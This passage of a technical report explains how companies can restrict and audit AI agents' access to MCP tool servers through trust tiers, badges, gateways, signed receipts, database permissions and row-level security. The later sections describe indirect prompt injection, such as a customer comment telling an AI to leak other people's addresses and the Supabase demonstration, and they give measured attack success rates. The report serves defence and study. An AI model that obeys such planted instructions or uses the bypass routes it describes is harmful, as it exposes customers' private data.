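Revocation moves an agent down to the anonymous tier, which must be the lowest because an agent placed any lower could move back up by withholding its name. The company should therefore offer anonymous callers only what it would be content to give an agent it has just banned. In the example, that is the public help articles.

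Under CapiscIO's rule, the server rejects a bad badge instead of treating it as no badge. This is better because an honest agent with an expired badge finds out at once that it needs a new one, and the company gets a record when somebody tries to use a revoked one. The rule can still seem unfair to careless but honest agents, since one with an expired badge can't search the help articles, while a program with no badge can.

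CapiscIO distinguishes callers with an API key from badge holders and anonymous callers. If the company revokes an agent's badge but not its API key, the agent keeps the access the key gives. For tools that read private data, CapiscIO's MCP package has a `require_badge` setting that rejects anonymous callers and those with only an API key.

### Where the tier comes from

In Microsoft's proxy example, the calling program passes the proxy an identifier ending in `agent-1`, a trust score of 600, a list of the agent's capabilities and the name of the tool. The proxy compares the score with the tool's threshold, but it doesn't check that the caller is `agent-1` or that `agent-1` has a score of 600. If the calling program copies these values from the request, any agent can claim a score of 1,000 and pass every threshold.

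A server could easily accept an unverified trust score, since Microsoft's specification requires the client to attach its identifier, trust score and capabilities to each request. The specification describes a separate step for verifying clients but doesn't include it among the six checks it lists for a tool call. In its worked example, a caller whose score arrives as an argument gets a result marked `trust_verified=true`. Whoever installs the software has to make sure that clients are verified first and that the score comes from the company's records.

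A trustworthy score doesn't help if the server looks it up under a false name. The package listed by pkgstats follows good practice by getting its scores from an outside service and denying the call if that service fails. But it looks up the score by the name in the header, so an impostor who copies a well-rated agent's name gets that agent's score. The documentation for agentgateway, a gateway that supports MCP, warns against basing access decisions on any header the client controls.

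*protect-mcp* leaves setting an agent's tier to the "host", the program it is built into. The host should verify the agent's signature, then use the verified key to look up the agent's tier in the company's register. It could also use the level in a badge after checking the registry's signature. If no host sets a tier, the lockout described earlier occurs. An administrator should not try to fix this by changing `default_tier` in the policy file from unknown to signed-known, because that setting, if the software applied it, would put strangers in the signed-known tier too.

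The tier must also be recent. Microsoft's server caches a successful verification for ten minutes by default. If it caches the score too, an agent that the company demotes just after verification could make about 200 more calls under the toolkit's default limit of 100 calls in five minutes. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends checking expiry and revocation on every call.

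### A badge that grants no authority

*RFC-002* states that a badge only proves identity and "does NOT grant authority". Servers must use a policy engine, a program that applies the company's access rules, to determine what an agent may do. Developers may not instead write code that lets a particular badge holder use a particular service.

In the example in CapiscIO's own package, the guard line above `read_database` checks only the badge's level, not whether the company wants that agent to read the database. Anyone with a web domain can reach level 2, so in practice the badge seems to confer access.

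CapiscIO could answer that the guard is itself a small policy engine, and *RFC-006* says that a policy stored on the server is enough for simple deployments. The shortcut is also more defensible within one organisation, which is all that *RFC-006* covers, provided outsiders can't reach the server. But the permission half of the rule is still missing. The package's fuller configuration lists trusted issuers and permitted tool names, but it has no list of permitted agents. (In the sample, the permitted names begin with `read_` or `list_`, while the function underneath is `execute_query`. Unless the developer gives the tool another name, the guard would presumably refuse everybody.)

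CapiscIO handles authority in a separate draft, *RFC-008* (2026), which defines "authority envelopes", signed statements of what an agent may do and who gave it that power. Until a company uses something like these, it can add a lookup below the guard line that checks its own permission list.

### Where to put the check

*RFC-006* requires enforcement points to be "non-bypassable", but lets developers build them into the tool's code, a proxy in front of one server, or a gateway shared by many servers. A call can bypass each in a different way.

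A check in the tool's code can use any information available to the tool, including which table or file it is about to open. It works however the call arrives, but if a developer forgets to add it to a new tool, that tool runs for everyone. If the check is a Python decorator, its position also matters, because Python applies decorators from the bottom up. If a developer puts the check above the decorator that registers the function as an MCP tool, the server may register the unguarded version. CapiscIO's wrapper for MCP servers avoids this by registering and guarding the tool in one line, `@server.tool(min_trust_level=2)`.

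A proxy protects every tool on a server without changes to the tools' code. *protect-mcp* does this for local servers by passing text between the client and the server and blocking calls that break the policy. But only the client's configuration file makes the server start through the proxy, so a user, or an agent that can run commands, could start the server directly.

*protect-mcp* also checks only `tools/call` requests and passes on all other messages. MCP lets servers offer files as "resources", which clients fetch with `resources/read` requests. If the company's server offered the contracts as resources too, an agent below the minimum for `read_file` could still fetch them.

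Renaming a tool can also remove its minimum. In the sample policy for *protect-mcp*, `admin_tool` has a minimum of signed-known, but the catch-all rule for unlisted tools sets only a limit of 500 calls an hour. If someone renamed the tool `admin_tool_v2`, any caller could use it. The catch-all should be the strictest rule in the file.

A gateway lets a company set rules for many servers in one place, but some gateway policies are too coarse to enforce a minimum tier. iximiuz Labs' *Control MCP Tool Access with Fine-Grained Policies*, a lesson on the gateway Pomerium, begins with policies that decide only who may connect. Under these policies, a caller who can connect to list code repositories can also create one, because both tools are on the same server. The gateway has to check each tool call, since hiding a tool from the caller's list doesn't stop a client from calling it by name.

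The biggest weakness of a gateway is that any client that can reach the MCP server directly avoids every check. According to LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)*, the server has no built-in way to tell whether a request came through the gateway. LiteLLM's gateway therefore signs a token for each call it forwards, and the server rejects calls without one.

The token lasts five minutes by default, and anyone who obtains it can use it. Its audience field, which specifies the service that may accept it, defaults to "mcp". If several servers behind the gateway accept that value, a malicious one could send the tokens it receives to the others. Giving each server its own audience would prevent this. The token also names the tool that the gateway approved, but LiteLLM's sample server doesn't compare that name with the tool being called. The company can also set its firewall so that only the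 gateway can reach the server. It should both check tokens and restrict access with the firewall, since firewall rules change.

| Enforcement point | What it can use | How a call can miss it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's code | The arguments and the data itself | A developer leaves out the check, or another tool reads the same table | Registering and guarding each tool in one step |
| Proxy | The tool's name and arguments | The client starts the server directly, or uses a message the proxy doesn't check | Denying unlisted tools and messages; keeping the server out of the user's reach |
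| Gateway | The caller, the server and often the tool | The client contacts the server's own address | A firewall and a signed token for each call |

A company with many servers might check tiers at the gateway, where the check is harder to forget, and use the tool's code to check permissions for particular files and rows. It also has to keep the database password away from the agents, because an agent with the password could query the database without going through the MCP server.

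Many servers have no authentication to bypass, including two in five of those in the TapAuth scan. Every caller to such a server is anonymous, so any minimum above the lowest tier would refuse everyone. Akamai found that an MCP server for Pinot, an analytics database, let anyone who could reach it run queries. The server checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, and Akamai considers a full remote takeover of the database possible. StarTree has since added OAuth, but it is off by default. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such database servers are.

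### What the checks cost in time

CapiscIO's *Enforcement First Security* claims that verification adds less than a millisecond of delay and gives an example of 0.618 milliseconds. *mcp-guard*, an unrelated gateway documented on docs.rs, also adds less than a millisecond, according to its developer. Both figures are in line with Zhou's result for a different system. At the call times Zhou gives, CapiscIO's example would lengthen a call by between 0.1 and 1.2 per cent.

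Developers made all these measurements on their own software, and CapiscIO's probably leaves out the slowest step, checking for revocation. That step isn't among the ten checks CapiscIO lists on the same page. *RFC-002* has an online server send the registry two requests for it, one about the badge and one about the agent. If each request took 20 milliseconds, the two together would take about 65 times as long as the verification.

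Saving the answers for five minutes nearly removes this delay. An agent making 100 calls a minute would need one pair of lookups for every 500 calls, which adds an average of 0.08 milliseconds per call. However, a revoked agent may keep its access for up to five minutes. The company could use saved answers for order totals and live ones for payment records, where a delay of 40 milliseconds hardly matters.

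An outside policy engine can add further checks. *protect-mcp*'s sample configuration waits up to 200 milliseconds for the engine to respond and denies the call if it doesn't. An overloaded engine would therefore slow the agents down at first, then block their calls once its responses took longer than the limit.

### Keeping a file tool in its folder

Suppose agent C has passed every check and may read the contracts. `read_file` still has to open only the files that C's permission covers.

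The previous section suggested moving sensitive contracts to their own folder. The company might now have `/files/contracts` for ordinary agreements and `/files/contracts-board` for the merger. Checking that the path C requests begins with `/files/contracts` would not confine C to the first folder, because `/files/contracts-board/merger.pdf` begins with the same characters. C could read the merger agreement too.

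Anthropic's filesystem server, published as an example for other developers, had this flaw. Cymulate, the security company that discovered it, describes a "naive prefix-matching check" that accepted any path beginning with the name of an approved folder. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, dates the disclosure to 2 July 2025.

*EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for Cymulate on the server, describes a second flaw, which involved symbolic links. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another place on the disk. If a link inside the approved folder pointed outside it, the server could follow the link and open whatever was there. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates this flaw 7.3 out of 10 for severity. Version 2025.7.01 of the server fixed both flaws.

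A tier check would have worked correctly in either case. C is signed-known, which is the tool's minimum tier, and has permission to use the tool. The fault was in the code that ran after the check.

To confine a file tool, the server should work out the file's real location, following any links and any `..` steps to a parent folder. It should then check that the location is inside `/files/contracts/`, with the final slash, and open exactly the file it checked. Otherwise someone might replace the file with a link after the check but before the server opens it. The company can also run the server under an operating system account that can't read the board's folder, so that a mistake in the path check causes an error instead of leaking the board's files.

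### Read-only databases

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a similar failure in Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL. The server was supposed to allow only reads, but a crafted query could bypass the restriction and run any SQL statement. Anthropic had already retired the server in July 2025, but its main package still had 21,000 downloads a week in August. That count includes automated downloads and doesn't measure how many companies were using the server with real data.

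Other servers had the same problem. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a September bulletin, reports a way around the read-only limit in a PostgreSQL server from AWS Labs. On databases that customers ran themselves, it could let an attacker run commands on the computer hosting the database. The attacker didn't need to log in. They only had to plant a statement in content that the server would process while a legitimate user was working with it, so a tier check on the caller would have passed.

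Forkast reports another flaw, in Postgres MCP Pro, that could let a query use PostgreSQL functions to read files on the computer running the database. In the example company, a flaw like that could let an agent use `query_orders` to read files that `read_file` would refuse to open. Forkast argues that developers are treating checks in the MCP server as if they were limits in the database.

These servers blocked SQL they recognised as dangerous and let the rest through. SQL is a large language, and the check fails if its author overlooks one way of writing a dangerous statement. A read-only database account prevents changes whether or not a check recognises the statement as dangerous. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2026) recommends connecting the MCP server through a dedicated account with only the privileges it needs, so that the database enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it".

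The company could give each of its order tools its own account. The account for `order_totals` would have access only to a view (a saved query that behaves like a table) of monthly totals. Even an attacker who could send that tool any SQL couldn't use it to fetch an address.

A read-only account can sometimes change data. In PostgreSQL, a stored function normally runs with the rights of whoever calls it, so a read-only account can't use one to delete orders. But a developer can define a function to run with its owner's rights, and a read-only account may then be able to delete orders by calling it. The company should check which functions of that kind the account can call.

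### Whose rows, and whose question

The courier may read delivery addresses only for its own deliveries. With row-level security, the database adds a condition, such as `courier = current_user`, to every query on a table. If the server sends each courier's requests through that courier's own database account, a query for all addresses returns only the addresses for that courier's deliveries. The server must not connect as an administrator, because administrators' accounts bypass row-level security, as AWS warns.

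With hundreds of couriers, the company might prefer to use one shared account and have the server set a variable to the courier's name before each query. But in PostgreSQL, a query can also change such a variable, so this arrangement is safe only if the tool runs a fixed query and accepts only values, such as an order number, from the agent.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* describes a chat agent that answers customers' questions about their orders and can read the whole orders table. If the agent's only tool is `execute_sql`, one customer can trick it into revealing another's orders. Google Cloud says that telling the agent to follow the access rules usually isn't enough. It recommends a narrow tool, `lookup_active_order`, that gets the customer's identity from a source the agent can't change and adds it to the query.

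The database can instead receive proof of the user's identity and apply its own rules. In *From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control*, Lee shows how to do this with Neo4j, a database that stores records as linked nodes. Lee works for the company that makes Neo4j. In his demonstration, a manager, an analyst and an outsider ask an AI assistant for the latest on a company called Globex.

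In an ordinary setup, the MCP server would log in to the database with one password for everybody, and all three would get the same answer. Lee's version works like this:

1. The user logs in through an identity provider, which issues a signed token naming the user's group.
2. The assistant's software sends the token to the MCP server with each tool call.
3. The MCP server forwards the token to the database along with the query.
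4. The database checks the token's signature, matches the group to one of its own roles, and runs the query with that role's permissions.

The query is the same for all three users. The manager gets all three documents in the database, including the board's strategy memo. The analyst gets the internal and public documents without the `internal_notes` field, where analysts write their candid opinions. The outsider gets only the public documents, with fewer details. No prompt can make the model reveal the memo to the outsider, because the database never sends it in response to the outsider's query.

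Lee ran this on his own computer with a handful of records, and he reports no attempt to break it. Someone also has to label every document correctly. When Lee wrote, most ready-made AI applications couldn't pass tokens on this way, so a company would probably have to build its own.

The design also gives the database the manager's identity but not the agent's, so the database cannot distinguish a request made through agent C from one made by an unknown program that has obtained the manager's token. A company that wants a minimum tier has to enforce it before the query reaches the database.

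Forwarding one token also makes theft more damaging. MCP requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it. If the database followed the same rule, the issuer would have to make one token valid for both, and anyone who stole it from the MCP server could use it at the database. Red Hat recommends exchanging the token at each step. The identity provider takes the user's token and issues a new one that is valid only for the next service, has narrower permissions and expires sooner. The new token names both the user and the software acting for the user.

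With both names, the company can limit each call to what the user and the agent are both allowed to do:

allowed = permissions(user) ∩ permissions(agent).

If the manager can read everything but agent C can read only the contracts folder, C cannot read the payroll, even when the manager asks for it. The token exchange adds a request to the identity provider at each step, unless the software can reuse a recent token. Red Hat presents the design as work in progress, not as part of a supported product.

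## What the record of a decision proves

The server records each decision before it runs a tool or refuses a call. Someone may need that record months later, for example when a customer complains that a stranger has seen their orders. Its value then depends on what the server wrote down and who could have changed it since.

### One refusal on record

Take the company's original server, where a single `query_orders` tool had a minimum of signed-known. Agent B, whose key the company doesn't recognise, calls the tool and the server refuses. Under Farley's draft, the server could then issue a decision receipt, a signed record of one decision to allow or deny a tool call. With invented values and shortened hashes, it might look like this:

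```
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "tool_name": "query_orders",
    "decision": "deny",
    "reason": "tier_insufficient",
    "agent_tier": "unknown",
    "required_tier": "signed-known",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:5c1e...",
    "session_id": "ses_41d9",
    "previousReceiptHash": "sha256:90b7...",
    "issued_at": "2026-09-14T09:26:31Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:7Hq2..."
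  },
  "signature": { "alg": "EdDSA", "kid": "sb:issuer:7Hq2...", "sig": "e04a..." }
}
```

The signature covers everything in `payload`. To compute `policy_digest`, the server hashes each policy file, lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list. If the company publishes the files, an outsider can repeat the calculation and confirm which rules the server recorded as applied.

The receipt has no field for B's name or key. Agent A, which signs nothing, would get a receipt that differed only in the session, the time and the values derived from them. So an auditor can't tell from these receipts whether forty refusals came from one persistent agent or from forty different ones. Farley offers an optional field, `action_ref`, which contains a hash of the agent's identifier, the action, the permissions it needs and the time. Someone who already knows those values can match them to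 the receipt.

CapiscIO's log schema has nearly the opposite strengths:

| | Farley's receipt | CapiscIO's log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | No name; a hash that includes it is optional | The agent's identifier and, if it has a badge, the badge's serial number |
| Standing | The agent's tier and the minimum (both optional) | "badge", "apikey" or "anonymous" |
| Rules | A hash of the policy files (optional) | A version label |
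| Time | Required | No field |
| Protection against changes | A signature, and an optional link to the previous receipt | No field |
| Query | An optional hash | An optional hash |

CapiscIO describes its log entries as tamper-evident, but nothing in the schema would reveal an edit. A company can add its own fields, and would want to include a time, a signature and the badge's level. Otherwise, an auditor would have to ask the registry for the level, because CapiscIO advises servers to discard the badge after checking it. The schema's standard reasons for refusal don't include an insufficient level.

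### What a chain of receipts reveals

If someone edits B's receipt without the company's private key, the signature check fails. To reveal a missing receipt, each one also contains the hash of the whole receipt before it, including that receipt's signature:

link in receipt *n* + 1 = SHA-256(receipt *n*).

Suppose B's refusal is receipt 500 of 1,000. If someone deletes it, the link in receipt 501 no longer matches the receipt that now comes before it.

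*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of a similar chain with ten entries against five attacks: edits, deletions from the middle, changes of order and two kinds of forgery. Each attack was tried 100 times, and the check caught all 500 attempts. This result is expected mathematically, because the attackers didn't have the secret key. None of the attacks removed entries from the end.

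Removing receipts from the end is much easier. If the company deletes receipts 998 to 1,000, the remaining 997 still form an unbroken chain. Farley warns that the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually the latest one. The company also has the signing key, so it could delete receipt 500 and then rebuild and sign the 500 receipts after it.

Outside timestamps make it harder to rebuild receipts later. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) adds a requirement for them to Farley's format and recommends getting one at least every 24 hours. A company that rebuilt last month's receipts could get only today's timestamps for them. But timestamps don't reveal whether the last receipts are missing, since the company can withhold those receipts along with their timestamps. To prevent that, the company has to send the number of receipts and the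 latest hash to someone else, for example by emailing them to the auditor every night. If there are several auditors, they should compare what they receive, because the company could keep two internally consistent sets of receipts and show them to different auditors.

Some formats replace the signature with an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key that the writer and the checker share. The test above used an HMAC, and so did the first implementation of the receipts that *Correctover Conformance Shape (CCS)* (Wang, 2026) describes. Anyone who can check such a record can also forge one, so HMACs suit a company checking its own logs better than an outside audit. Wang's draft now also specifies Ed25519 signatures.

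### False records with valid signatures

If a bug makes the server skip a receipt, the next receipt links to the one before the gap and everything still verifies. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as a non-goal for this reason.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much a hash chain helps when the software writing the log is at fault. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and altered aider to write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a separate log of the traffic between aider and the model, and comparing the two logs revealed every omission and addition.

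In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found a fault nobody had planted: SWE-agent, a widely used research tool for coding agents, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its own records in 19 of 28 runs. A log can therefore be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. These tests used short coding tasks and the logs of agents' software, so they don't show how often an MCP server loses receipts.

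A server can also sign a receipt for a mistaken decision. If an administrator accidentally pastes B's key into the company's register, B's next call to `query_orders` produces a receipt with the decision `allow` and the tier signed-known. The receipt's signature and chain are valid, and its policy digest is correct unless the register is one of the policy files. To check the tier, an auditor would need B's original signed request and evidence of how the company verified the key's owner. The company could store both and include a hash of the request in the receipt.

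The format doesn't stop the company from signing a refusal for a call that it answered. The value of its receipts as evidence therefore depends on whom the auditor is investigating. They are useful outside evidence about Agent C's calls, because C can't write them, but in an investigation of the company they are the company's own account. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign the receipts, so that the agent's owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's log. It acknowledges that a service could collude with the agent's operator to sign false receipts, and that the owner couldn't detect this from a single receipt.

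Even an accurate receipt records only the decision. An `allow` receipt for C doesn't prove that the query ran or that the database returned anything. In Farley's design, the server issues a second receipt for that after the tool finishes. Wang's format also records the outcome separately from the decision, and uses "unknown" as the outcome when a crash interrupts the call.

### When a second signature counts

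Farley lets a receipt include evidence for the decision. When the accountant's agent reads `payment_records`, for instance, the company could attach a statement from a business registry that the accountant's firm exists. The name of the registry is only text that the company typed. Farley's rule for independent evidence, which also came up in connection with tiers, sets four conditions:

1. The statement has its own signature.
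2. The auditor gets the public key from somewhere other than the receipt, and it matches the key named in the statement.
3. The auditor has separate grounds for believing that the company doesn't control that key.
4. The signature is valid for the exact statement.

The third condition stops the company from corroborating itself. Requiring a different key wouldn't be enough, because the company can generate a second one.

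A second statement under the company's control adds nothing because the company could produce it whether or not it was true. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(statement, if true) / P(statement, if false).

If the company is prepared to lie, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds don't change. If an outside registry would confirm 95 per cent of real firms and mistakenly confirm 1 per cent of invented ones, its confirmation would multiply the odds by 95.

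This argument is about dishonesty. A second log from a separate system in the same company can still reveal an accident, such as a receipt the server failed to write.

Even an independent statement may have little bearing on the decision, because the registry signs only the kind of evidence, the result, a reference to what it checked and, optionally, a date. It does not sign the tool's name or the decision itself.

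### Hashing the query

A log containing every query in full would be a second copy of sensitive information, often with more readers than the database. Farley and CapiscIO both forbid tool arguments in their records and offer a hash of them instead. If C's operator later disputes which customer C asked about, the company can produce the original query and show that it matches the hash.

Farley's optional `payload_digest` field can include a preview of the payload's first 256 characters along with the hash. The query `{"customer":"482913"}` has only 21 characters, so the preview would show the whole query, which the same draft prohibits. The company should leave the preview out.

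The hash alone can also reveal the customer. Although nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, anyone can guess a query, hash it and compare the hash with the logged one. If the only unknown is a six-digit customer number, there are a million possible queries, and a laptop that computes a million hashes a second would try them all in one second. CapiscIO's suggested method makes guessing easier because it puts the query into a standard form before hashing, which leaves only one spelling to try for each number. The hashes would fit in a 32-megabyte table, which someone could use to look up every such query in the log.

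Adding a date from the past year raises the number of possible queries to 365 million, which would take about six minutes to guess. A random 16-byte order code would make guessing infeasible. The protection depends on how unpredictable the query is, and many useful database queries are short and predictable.

One remedy is to use an HMAC in place of the plain hash:

fingerprint = HMAC(secret key, query).

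Without the key, someone who steals the log can't test guesses about a query, and an outside auditor can't check the company's account of it. Gomes Marques therefore defines a separate result, `verified_keyed`, for receipts that pass every other check but whose fingerprint only the key's holder can reproduce. An auditor who gets the key from the company can also run the million guesses. Once the key is destroyed, no one can ever check the fingerprints made with it, which helps with requests to erase personal data but hinders any later investigation.

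In another option in Farley's draft, each field gets its own random salt of at least 16 bytes. The server hashes the salt together with the value and keeps the salt out of the receipt, because an attacker who had the salt could include it in each guess. To settle a dispute about one query, the company reveals that query and its salt, and every other query stays private. Fresh salts also hide repetition, whereas an HMAC under a single key gives the same fingerprint whenever an agent repeats a query. But the company has to keep all the salts, and if it loses one, or claims to have lost it, nobody can check that query.

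### Records from protected hardware

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a way to reduce how much an auditor has to trust the company. cMCP, an open-source gateway, checks each tool call inside a protected area of the processor, whose memory the machine's operator can't read or change. The processor signs an attestation that identifies the code and the policy in that area, and the gateway signs its records there. An auditor can then check that the gateway applied the approved policy and that nobody edited the records afterwards.

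The auditor now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the firmware beneath the protected area. The design also assumes that the attacker doesn't have physical access to the machine. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. If the company keeps its servers in its own building, then the company, whose honesty is in question, has the physical access that the design assumes an attacker lacks. Hosting the gateway with a cloud provider would help, as long as the provider and the company don't collude.

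Protected hardware doesn't correct wrong inputs. If the company's register lists B's key by mistake, the gateway will apply the policy to the wrong tier and sign the result. cMCP was a preview release in July 2026, and its records cover the gateway but not the tool server behind it. It can also run on ordinary machines, where its records don't have the hardware guarantee. By default it produces one signed record per session, so a company that wants a record for each call has to configure cMCP to produce them.

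### A month of receipts

Suppose an auditor receives the company's receipts for September, which show 11,960 allowed calls to `query_orders` and 40 refusals. The company claims that no agent below the signed-known tier read any orders that month.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes settling four things before opening such records: the exact policy, the actions and period, which records will count as evidence and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecided. Zhao points out that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses, but that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

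Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One receipt showing that an unknown agent was allowed, and another showing that the query ran and returned orders, would be enough. The company would have signed both receipts, and it would have had little reason to invent evidence against itself.

If every receipt looks correct, the auditor can draw only limited conclusions. The signatures show that the company's key signed these decisions, and the policy digests show which rules the company says it applied. If the auditor also received a count and a hash every night, those show that nobody has since removed or rewritten receipts. The receipts can't show that the server wrote one for every call, and reading them more carefully won't help. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a panel of human readers noticed only 37 per cent of altered records.

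The auditor needs a second record that the company can't change, such as a query log kept by the cloud provider that runs the database. Dai and colleagues had a comparable record in one test, where the model provider's copies of all 708 calls matched their own log exactly.

Suppose the provider's log shows 11,963 queries from the tool's database account, three more than there are receipts. The extra queries might be calls without receipts, automatic retries, or an administrator using the same account. Zhao describes a similar case, constructed for teaching, in which a mail gateway delivered four emails but the agent's log listed three. The verdict was that no one could tell from the records whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have sent it from the shared account. If the company lets only the tool use its database account, it can rule out the administrator.

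If the two logs match query for query, the auditor can conclude that every query through that account had a receipt. The auditor still needs to check the tiers. If the company has kept the original signed requests, a script can verify all 11,960 signatures again, and a person can then ask how the company established who owned each key on its register. The auditor can't repeat the check for a call if the company has deleted the request to protect a customer's privacy. None of these records shows what an agent did with the orders after it received them.

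## What a minimum tier does not stop

A minimum tier keeps out agents the company doesn't recognise, so most of the remaining danger comes from recognised agents. A customer's private records can still leak through them even when the tier works as designed.

### Fourteen attacks in a simulation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured which attacks an identity check stops and which need something else. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for offices such as admissions and financial aid, and put up to four checks between a request and the data:

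1. The request has a signature that verifies under the sender's key. Any key will do.
2. A certificate ties that key to an organisation. One of the eight organisations must have issued it to its own agent, and it must be neither expired nor revoked.
3. The agent about to handle the request is running its approved model, tools and prompt.
4. Each database read or write obeys fixed rules, for example that one organisation may not change another's records.

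Agent B would pass the first check but fail the second because its key is unrecognised. The first two checks together are therefore the closest match to a minimum tier of signed-known.

The researchers wrote 14 attacks with five wordings each. They tried every wording three times on five models, for a planned 75 runs per attack, and added the checks one at a time. A panel of five AI models then voted on whether each attack had failed. For six of the attacks, the share of runs in which it failed was:

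| Attack | No checks | Signature | Signature and certificate | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| An impostor presents a certificate from an unrecognised authority | 53% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Somebody secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 19% | 13% | 71% |
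| Notes that the agent reads contain a hidden instruction | 51% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 21% | 23% | 32% |

Across all 14 attacks, the average rose from 43 per cent with no checks to 61 per cent with signatures and certificates, and to 84 per cent with all four checks. The rise to 61 per cent came almost entirely from five attacks in which the caller had no key, a bad certificate or a revoked organisation behind it. The average for those five rose from 48 to 99 per cent, while the average for the other nine rose only from 40 to 41 per cent.

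Even the successes need qualification. Nguyen and Husain call the second attack in the table "stolen certificate", but it was closer to a forgery. A thief who had also stolen the private key would pass both checks until somebody revoked the certificate. The check stopped the attack by a compromised partner organisation because the partner was already on the revocation list, so the simulation didn't test how long anyone would take to notice the compromise.

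On average, the hidden instruction failed about half the time, regardless of which checks were in place. The rate varied widely between models, and the attack never failed on two of them but failed 93 per cent of the time on another.

A simulation like this can show that the checks make the right decisions when they run and don't interfere with ordinary tasks, which succeeded in 91 per cent of runs without the checks and 92 per cent with them. It can't show how often real attackers would succeed, because the researchers designed many of the attacks around the checks and ran everything in a single program on one computer. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, so the rates at which models refused attacks on their own are a poor guide to how often newer ones would. For three attacks, the researchers reasoned out some of the figures instead of testing them. They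 also treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, so the changes in the last row of the table aren't evidence of an effect.

### A known agent with a planted instruction

Suppose agent C belongs to a firm that answers customers' questions for the company. The company lets C use the original `query_orders` tool, which returns an order and any comment the customer typed at checkout. One customer types a comment asking any AI that reads it to look up other people's orders and include their addresses in its reply.

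C's model receives the comment in the same stream of text as its operator's instructions, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which text to obey. If it obeys the comment, C requests the other orders. The server allows every request because each has C's valid signature, C is signed-known, and C has permission to query orders. The server also writes a correct receipt for each request.

Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read rather than sending it to the agent.

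C has become a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority for somebody who lacks it. The name dates from the 1980s, when a programmer described a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where billing records were kept. A user told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the bills.

Changing the minimum tier can't fix this, because the access rule depends only on the agent, the action, the tool and the data. C might request order 500 because its buyer has a question, or because a stranger planted an instruction in a comment. All four inputs are the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same result. A minimum high enough to block the planted request would also block the legitimate one.

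The compiler could have used the user's permissions instead of its own. An agent can similarly be restricted to the permissions it shares with its user, as described earlier. This works well when the attacker is the user, such as a customer who asks a chat agent for someone else's order. But C's user may be a support worker who is entitled to see every order, while the attacker is someone else who only wrote a comment.

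The planted text can also come from another firm's MCP server, if C is connected to one, because a malicious server can put instructions in a tool's description. The company's server doesn't receive those descriptions, so it can't trace C's sudden request for 200 addresses back to them.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to text that may contain malicious instructions, and a way to send data to the attacker. An agent with all three can read the instructions, fetch the data and send it to the attacker without further help. If one of the three is removed, the attacker can still do other harm but can't use the agent to steal data in this way.

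In 2025, the security firm General Analysis demonstrated the problem using the MCP server of Supabase, a database hosting company. In its scenario, a developer asks the AI assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains planted instructions. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the instructions direct the agent to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker can see.

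The assistant belonged to the developer and was logged in to the right database, so it would have passed an identity check. The database had row-level security, but the assistant connected through an administrative role that bypasses it. Willison points out that this single MCP server supplied all three parts of the trifecta. The demonstration shows that the setup allowed such a leak, but not that anyone had used it against a real customer.

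The minimum tier for each tool has to take into account which other tools the same agent can use. In the ticket system, customers could write to the assistant and the assistant could write back, and each feature was harmless separately. A company that sets minimums tool by tool might reasonably give both a low one, since a support reply is neither secret nor destructive. But an agent that can also read private tables can send their contents out in a reply.

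In the example company, data can leave through the answer C sends to the customer. Blocking C's access to email and the web wouldn't close that route, because answering customers is C's job.

### How often planted instructions work

Success rates in recent tests range from zero to more than 40 per cent, depending on the model, the attacks and the scoring.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final message. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2 per cent of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation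 they were attacking and knew which action to aim for, so the researchers describe the results as an upper bound on one-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks work.

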